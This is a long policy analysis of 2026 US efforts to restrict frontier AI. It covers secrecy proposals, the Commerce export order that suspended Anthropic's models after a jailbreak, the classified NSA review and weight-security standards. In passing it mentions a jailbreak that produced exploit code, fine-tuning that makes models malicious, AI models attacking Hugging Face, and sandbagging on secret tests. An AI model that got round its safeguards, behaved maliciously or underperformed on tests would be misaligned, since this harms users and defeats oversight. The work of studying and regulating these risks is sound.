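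Suppose a researcher discovers that a few hundred harmless-looking training examples strip the safeguards from several companies' open models. Part (b) would make this secret, so she could not lawfully warn the companies or the people who run their models. Research on how models go wrong could also be treated as secret. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Other researchers need that finding to prevent the problem, but a cautious lawyer might read it as instructions for removing safeguards.

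An exception could let researchers report a finding to affected developers and government testers. It would not help an independent scientist who wanted to check the finding, and people who run downloaded models are hard to identify and notify.

The same definition is too narrow for one of Mark and Scher's main aims. It would not cover a method for models to train their successors without human supervision if the method saved too little computing power and did not affect weapons safeguards. A laboratory could then publish the method, even though it might make losing control of AI much more likely.

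An agency could avoid some of these problems by listing specific techniques, but publishing the list would tell spies and rivals which methods to investigate. If the agency kept the list secret, independent researchers would have to guess what they may publish, and a court would probably object to punishing them for guessing wrong.

### The bills of 2026

The best-known AI bills of 2026 would regulate models or punish people who copy them, and several would require more disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make companies publish information about their frontier models, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November.

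The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This wording resembles the Pentagon Papers test, but an order to stop building something should be easier to defend than an order to stop publishing.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stronger limits in September. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares to the penalties for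 unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, but it addresses misaligned AI more directly than secrecy would, because it applies to the laboratory that makes a discovery as well as to those who might learn about it.

Another proposal, Senator Bill Hagerty's BLADE Act, targets foreign organisations that copy American models by distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's answers. The government would publish a list of offenders and impose export controls and financial sanctions on them, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). The Senate bill with the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, which is before the U.S. Congress, would use secrecy only for evaluation, by having the Energy Department offer classified tests of advanced AI systems.

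Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the best approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps between having that knowledge and using it to do harm.

A classification statute could also conflict with the FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules. If a company discovered a dangerous training method during a safety incident, it might have to report the incident under the FRONTIER Act but keep the method secret under the classification statute. Congress would need to specify which officials could receive the full report and how much the company could tell the public.

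## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department stopped people everywhere from using Anthropic's two newest models. The letter relied on export controls, which restrict what Americans may send or reveal to foreigners. The models came back within three weeks, but the order showed that the government could cut off access to a private company's AI models without classifying anything. Congress and a new agency would probably need many months to put a classification statute into effect.

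### How one letter can require a licence

The Export Administration Regulations cover products with both civilian and military uses, including software and technical information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, where it is going and who will use it.

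BIS usually publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government keeps these letters private and has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

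If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylum holder. The term therefore covers a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco but not her Chinese colleague with a green card.

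Export controls can cover a private company's work even when the government has no stake in it, so officials do not have to meet the ownership test for ordinary classification. The company can keep sharing the item with Americans, who need no clearances. The department did not ask Congress for a new law because the 2018 Act already lets it control emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

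The regulations exempt information that is already public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the exemption for widely disseminated software, and a similar one covers published technology. A researcher who publishes a training method in a journal or on an open website generally puts it beyond export control, even if Chinese laboratories then use it.

### The shutdown and the return

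Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems. Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, was available to the public.

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before Anthropic exported the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

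The order did not bar Americans from using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. It also had to cut off its own foreign staff. Anthropic's older models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Taken literally, the letter let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, without a licence, though they still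 needed one for Fable 5.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Some accounts say the shutdown lasted 18 days, which is how long the order was in force, and others say 19, which is how long customers could not use Fable 5. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) uses the longer count.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

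The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. PBS News reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on the day of the letter, and that President Trump agreed with him.

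*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, publicly said the government acted because the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible reason, which is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report relied on one source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

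Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor, and said other public models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including its weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But if the result is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would have done little to stop anyone from repeating what Amazon's researchers did, since Commerce cannot withdraw a Chinese model.

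The order got the government some of what it wanted. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for their research. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused a polite request, the order was effective leverage. But this does not show that officials needed to restrict every foreign person in the world to get a better filter.

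Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it uses a fair and transparent process set out in law. It objected that officials had given only verbal evidence and that applying the same standard to its competitors would stop almost all new releases.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to concerns about foreign spying. But it finds no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

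The department also had to treat access to the model as an export, even though users only send questions and receive answers while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS needs more authority to control such access.

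The government's best argument may be that distillation could give a foreign laboratory some of Fable's abilities. But an engineer can also sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the rules still do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly than a copy of a program.

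Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds part of the government's position more plausible than this. He thinks weights are clearly technology, and that answers that help someone build a controlled cyber weapon may be too. On this view, Commerce could probably restrict foreign engineers' access to Anthropic's weight files and might be able to restrict some dangerous answers. It would still need to explain why Anthropic's filters were so poor that the only solution was to stop foreigners from asking Fable anything.

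Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to rule on that argument.

### Making policy by private letter

Even if the order was lawful, other developers could not tell from it how to avoid a similar one. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he had used, what evidence he had and whether other companies' models had the same abilities. They also asked whether he had skipped the required interagency review and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

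Some observers suspected that the export order was meant to punish Anthropic. In February, the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models from other developers. These facts do not prove that the order was a punishment, since Amazon's report concerned Anthropic's model, but the suspicion would have been easier to test if the government had published criteria.

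The order still affected other companies. PYMNTS, citing Politico, reported that a policy adviser who works with several large laboratories said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next laboratory to cooperate voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the distribution of their models if they did not follow the June executive order's route for early government access. After the Fable shutdown, companies may not regard that route as entirely voluntary.

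Hoefer, who is less critical of the department, notes that technology often moves faster than formal rules. He worries that a series of private decisions could become general policy before anyone has debated it. The administration has also worked on a rule to limit China's remote access to AI chips, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. That proposal concerns the use of computing power and would not settle who may use an American model.

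### Foreign employees

For two weeks, Anthropic could not let its foreign employees use its most capable models, which some of them had presumably helped build. The National (2026) reports that the ban covered employees in the United States on work visas. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that the same rule across the industry could make frontier AI unprofitable or even illegal to develop, because so many foreigners work on it. This is probably overstated, since many researchers born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, and the department could license others. But losing the rest could still be very damaging. Rozenshtein noted that a control on weights might exclude researchers a company needs to fix a security problem.

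Before the letter to Anthropic, administration officials had reportedly floated barring foreign employees at American laboratories from using frontier models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report in The Information for this account. Objections from the industry kept the idea out of the June executive order. The account is second-hand and officials did not adopt the idea, so it is weak evidence of a settled plan. Still, the letter temporarily imposed on Anthropic the restriction that officials had reportedly considered for the whole industry.

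Laboratories have to think about deemed exports even when the government has not restricted a model. If a foreign employee tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon, and the model gives her information that is already under export control, the company may have made a deemed export by letting her run the test. The article recommends vetting foreign staff according to risk instead of excluding them.

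### Customers and allies

The order was meant to keep attackers from using a model, but it also cut off Anthropic's paying customers without warning, including those defending against cyberattacks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries, where companies hoped to use such models to find and fix flaws.

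Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, some customers would have found it difficult to keep foreign employees from using the models. Customers often build a model into their own software, so an employee may use it without opening Claude. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that businesses might have to find every internal tool and AI agent that sent requests to the models, then stop foreign employees and contractors from using the models through them.

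Foreign customers had a more basic reason for concern. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University asked in The National why any company would rely on American AI for significant work if Washington could force its withdrawal "at any moment". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the shutdown strengthened European calls for home-grown AI and may encourage poorer countries to choose open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Three weeks is too short to show whether many customers switched. But showing that it can turn the service off makes it harder for Washington to persuade other countries to build on American AI.

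### A nuclear comparison

On 30 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that it would not be wrong to call frontier models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". AFP interpreted the remark as a tacit defence of the administration's recent controls (*CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, The Straits Times).

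Ratcliffe was talking about what the models can do, and he did not propose making the research behind them secret. The government's actions also show the limits of his comparison to nuclear weapons. Later that day, the Commerce Department allowed Fable 5 to return to the public worldwide because it was satisfied with the safeguards, but no government would give the public access to a nuclear weapon, whatever the safeguards.

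### Why the order left the methods alone

Lutnick restricted two models by name and did not mention the methods Anthropic had used to build them. An Indian engineer who had helped train Fable 5 could not use it during the ban, but she still knew how her team had trained it. The order did not stop her from explaining this to a colleague, although her employment contract would have stopped her from telling a competitor. The order therefore did not protect the algorithmic insights that Aschenbrenner thought most urgently needed protection.

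The Commerce Department might be able to write an order covering unpublished training methods, since a method is technical information and so looks more like "technology" than a conversation with Fable does. The department could try to require a licence before Anthropic explained a particular method to foreign staff. Researchers would then have to check a colleague's immigration status before discussing their work, and officials would have to know about the method to name it in the order.

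But the exemption for published information would leave a large gap. A company might need a licence to explain its method to one foreign employee, yet it could generally publish the method to the world without one. Most companies would not do this because it would help their competitors, but a university researcher who wanted the method widely known would not have that reason to hold back. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that models with published weights have also escaped export restrictions, because nobody can contain the copies after release.

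## The secret federal review of frontier models

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invites AI companies to let the government test their most capable models before releasing them to outside customers, and participation was meant to be voluntary. The government keeps its tests secret and later decided to keep the rules of the review secret too, but the companies' research still belongs to them.

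### What the order provides

The order originated in April, when Anthropic alarmed officials by announcing that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Trump planned to sign an earlier version in May but canceled the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the order he eventually signed as narrower.

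The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models" but does not publicly define them. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and to set a threshold for coverage. The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting CISA and White House officials. Because the tests measure only cyber capabilities, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the order.

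Suppose a company has nearly finished a new model. Under the order, the review would go roughly like this:

1. The company asks the government whether the model is covered.
2. If the NSA director decides that it is, the company gives officials access for up to 30 days.
3. The company and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.
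4. The company releases the model more widely.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as ending with public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else.

The company can refuse to take part at any stage. The order calls the framework voluntary and adds that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model.

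### Secret tests of private models

The benchmark fits easily within the ordinary classification rules. Officials produce it, so the government owns it, and publishing it could plausibly help an attacker. NSA testing does not make the model government property. The order calls for the government to protect the company's secrets through nondisclosure rules, safeguards against insiders and limits on how officials use the model. The engineers who trained the model could publish their method without breaking the order.

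Test results are a harder case, because they describe a private model but the government produces them. Officials could presumably classify a finding that a model can break into a particular kind of system. The order lets them share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which test showed it. Engineers without clearances would then struggle to fix the problem. The NNSA had to solve a similar problem before giving Anthropic its list of nuclear warning signs.

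The secrecy may also extend to tests that the government used to discuss openly. According to De Mooy, within days of the order the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to stop publishing its model assessments.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had asked it to begin with a limited release, and that it had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an "open access launch". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government had vetted the partners and that OpenAI acted under pressure. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given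 OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

The two releases were only 12 days apart, but the order's 30-day limit would not have covered that wait, because the partners already had the model. The framework also did not exist yet, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for completing it. OpenAI was therefore following an informal request, with no published criteria for approval and no deadline for officials to decide.

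### The August meeting

On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the finished framework. The administration said it would not publish the framework, so the public knows its contents mainly from people who spoke to reporters.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a framework for closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies were reportedly told to submit models nearly ready for launch for review by officials from several agencies. The government would hold the models in high-security environments and keep detailed access logs.

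Nolan quotes an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan thinks this may mean the company's own staff, but the phrase could also refer to government employees. If it does mean company staff, this restriction would be the part of the framework closest to a need-to-know rule for private research, although companies would have agreed to it.

Asking for nearly finished models also leaves a gap, because a company may use one internally for months before the model is ready to launch. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July included one that OpenAI had not released. A review just before launch would have come too late to prevent that attack.

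The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, including those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The NSA can download and test such a model without anyone's permission once it is public. But attackers can get the model at the same time, so the NSA has no early access and infrastructure operators have no time to fix their systems first.

### What the public knew by December

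Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the review found anything or led OpenAI to change the model.

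The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. The administration had not released it when Conner wrote about it on 13 October, and there was no sign of a published text by December.

By then Trump had also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for advanced AI. He announced it on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play in managing AI.

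At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the President's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models. These details come from *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), a report in RedState, a conservative outlet sympathetic to the administration. Clayton said the group had also planned how to make sure companies keep the voluntary safety commitments they signed at the White House in September.

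His other priority is getting companies to report incidents, perhaps by law. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Mandatory reporting would give the government more information about private AI development, but it would not make the research secret, and none of the Force's reported plans involves classifying it.

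### Licensing without a licence

Critics on the left and right say the voluntary review has become a licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed this. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, reaches a similar conclusion. Conner also wrote the October article, so his two pieces are not independent support.

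The legal objection is that Congress has not given the President this power. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit scheme would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one, and that courts would quickly stop a scheme that had neither. Informal control could be harder to challenge than a formal licence, because a company that agrees to a polite request has no decision for a court to review, as it would if it were refused a licence.

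I think the critics are right about GPT-5.6, because the government asked for a delay, OpenAI complied, and officials then approved the broad launch. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its newest models, so it had good reason to agree. It is less clear that every frontier model now needs approval. The public record contains one delayed release and one export order, and nobody outside the process knows how officials would respond if a company declined to take part. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", made through individual interventions without clear rules, which seems safer than calling it a general approval requirement.

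Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to authorise this temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI instead of the national security agencies.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would keep the NSA in charge of the review but make it compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models and information about how they trained and tested them. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological risks. Companies would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according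 to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

This would be an open licensing law in most respects. It would also put descriptions of private training methods in government files, which might reopen the question of what counts as information under government "control". Even if officials could classify their own copy, they probably could not stop the company from publishing the method.

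### The advantage of being in the room

Officials explained the framework to only a handful of companies, according to Nolan's source. Those companies can prepare their models for the review, while smaller competitors may never have seen its rules. Customers might also come to prefer models they regard as government-approved. That worries companies that release open weights, since some do not know whether they could submit a model.

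Being left out also has benefits, because a smaller company does not have to delay its launch or hand its model to the government, which could help it catch up. The choice of trusted partners probably matters more. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations have approved access, and nobody has published the criteria for joining them. A bank on the list can use a new model to find flaws in its software while a rival bank waits for access.

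Conner imagines the administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that this has happened. His example shows why the criteria matter, since outsiders would find it hard to notice such favouritism while the list and its rules are secret.

### Who checks the tests

The NSA helps set the threshold, and its director decides which models have crossed it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* criticises the use of a classified test for this decision. A poor test could miss a dangerous model or delay a harmless one, and scientists outside the government could not examine the test to find out why.

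In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models. These centres already do classified work and take no money from the developers whose models they would test. The security agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

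These centres would be independent of the AI companies but not of the government, because the Defense Department pays for much of their work. They could catch technical errors, but they might hesitate to accuse an important sponsor of favouritism. One of Gottheimer's objections to outside testers is that most lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review, but these centres do have clearances.

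### The case for keeping the tests secret

There are good reasons not to publish the tests themselves. A developer with the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold for review. Publishing a test might also reveal that the NSA knows about a flaw in some widely used software, or show attackers which tasks current models do best.

Semafor defends the secrecy partly by arguing that there is little to hide yet. Nobody fully understands how large language models work, and flying took decades of regulation and technical progress to become safe. On this view, the review is mainly useful for giving the government early warning of new offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Semafor concedes that nobody approves medicines or cars with secret tests, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence.

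The immaturity of the methods is a good reason not to fix detailed rules too early, but a weaker reason to hide them, because other scientists could help find the mistakes in new methods. The danger of revealing test questions also does not explain why the government must hide its deadlines, its criteria for partners or the number of models it has reviewed.

### Public thresholds and classified methods

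De Mooy suggests a compromise based on older export controls. For decades, the government published the encryption key lengths and chip performance levels at which its rules applied but kept its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret.

The comparison is useful but imperfect. A software company in the 1990s could count the bits in its encryption keys, but an AI company has to run experiments to find out how well its model can hack, and its results may differ from the NSA's. A public threshold can also reveal what the government is able to do. When officials readily allowed the export of 40-bit encryption, foreign customers could guess that the NSA was able to break it.

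Computing power is the closest equivalent to key length. Several American proposals set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts. But companies can find ways to stay below such a threshold, as the trial definition of restricted research showed, and De Mooy points out that further training can add dangerous abilities at little cost. She would use a threshold only to decide which models need a closer look.

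A workable version of the review might have two stages. First, the government would publish a computing-power threshold and a plain description of the worrying abilities, so that companies would know when to contact it. It would then use secret tests to decide whether a model was covered. Attackers would learn little from a published statement that the government reviews models able to break into well-defended networks without human help.

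De Mooy would add procedural rules that reveal nothing about the tests. The company could release its model when the deadline passed unless officials invoked a specific legal power. It would get written reasons for any restriction and could appeal to another government authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These figures would make delays and inconsistent treatment easier to see, but they would not show whether the secret tests were any good. The compromise would therefore work better if outside assessors with clearances could also examine the tests.

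### Published hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, from November 2026, would make more of the system public. The document lists no author or sponsor, so its political support is hard to judge. It proposes treating AI as the government treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, with stronger safeguards for greater hazards.

NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would develop a common scale of AI hazards and publish it within six months, together with the safeguards required at each level. The scale would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for handling different germs in laboratories.

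| | Executive Order 14409 and its framework | The November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Cyber capabilities in the order; reportedly "national security risks" in the framework | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Standards | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework | Published hazard levels and safeguards |
| Timing | Reportedly when a model is nearly ready for launch | While the company is building the model |
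| Examiners | Government officials who receive access to the model | Independent federal examiners inside the company |

The proposal draws on nuclear safety categories rather than the weapons secrecy that Ratcliffe's "digital nuclear weapons" remark brings to mind. The Atomic Energy Act keeps weapons designs secret, but a facility's safety category can be public because it describes how dangerous the facility is and what protection it needs. A published AI hazard level could likewise show that a company needs to guard its weights more closely without revealing how to train the model.

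The scale would be hard to write. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but there is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to escape human control. The proposal doesn't include one, only a recommendation that the agencies test the levels against real incidents. The levels might therefore begin as broad descriptions that examiners interpret differently at different companies.

The embedded examiners would have full access to facilities and models, so they could see risks that a review at launch would miss. They would also add to the number of people who could leak a company's secrets. The proposal's penalties are narrower than its nuclear comparison suggests, because its section on civil liability concerns AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. The proposal does not specify what would happen to a company that ignored the required safeguards on a purely commercial model.

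## Staff vetting and security standards without classification

The November 2026 proposal would publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Researchers have already worked out detailed standards for one of those safeguards, protecting model weights from theft. Companies could adopt these standards, or Congress could require them, without making any research secret. But the standards depend on trustworthy staff, and security clearances, the government's usual way of identifying them, exclude many of the foreigners who work at American laboratories.

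### RAND's five security levels

The best-known standard comes from RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government agencies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They range from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop a more capable attacker:

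| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor logins, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, bug bounties |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, an insider threat programme |
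| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests of staff, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence |

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels designed to stop insiders, so a company at SL2 might keep out most hackers and still lose its model weights to a disgruntled engineer. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2.

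The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a low limit unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements that nobody has been able to test, and RAND offers them as a guide for security teams, not a complete standard.

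The levels also cover only model weights. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed five parallel levels for knowledge of how to build models, and listed 44 ways to steal that knowledge. Insights need separate levels because a hardware limit on outgoing data can't stop a researcher from sharing a method from memory.

### What the top level demands

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning RAND's top security level into instructions that a company could follow. Security engineers from the laboratories work on it, and its acknowledgements include the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft, came out in March 2026. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

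The buildings would follow the intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. They would have soundproofed walls, shielding against radio signals and no windows unless safety codes required them. Staff would enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit only authorised people, and they could not bring in wireless devices. If secret material was kept outside a safe, guards would have to respond to an alarm within five minutes.

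The computers would have no connection to the internet. Inside their network, the weights would sit in smaller enclaves, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data could leave. Anyone moving more than that would have to carry it on encrypted drives. This might make it impractical for companies to train one model across several distant data centres, and Thiergart and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

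Every job would get one of five sensitivity levels. Even people at the lowest level would fill in a long questionnaire based on the one the government uses for security clearances, and the company would screen them again every 18 months. At the third level, employees would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they would also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they would accept restrictions after leaving the company.

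Only people at the fifth level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. These rules could make ordinary research difficult. The draft describes the fifth level as a role for the custodians of the weights, which suggests a small group, but it also puts every computer on the isolated network inside a protected area. Researchers who used that network would need either the strictest vetting or a custodian to escort them all day.

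Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private version of government clearance. They admit it may still be too weak against a determined intelligence agency, because a company can consult only the sources legally open to it. A laboratory might need classified contracts, information from the government or a new law to do better.

### Where the laboratories stand

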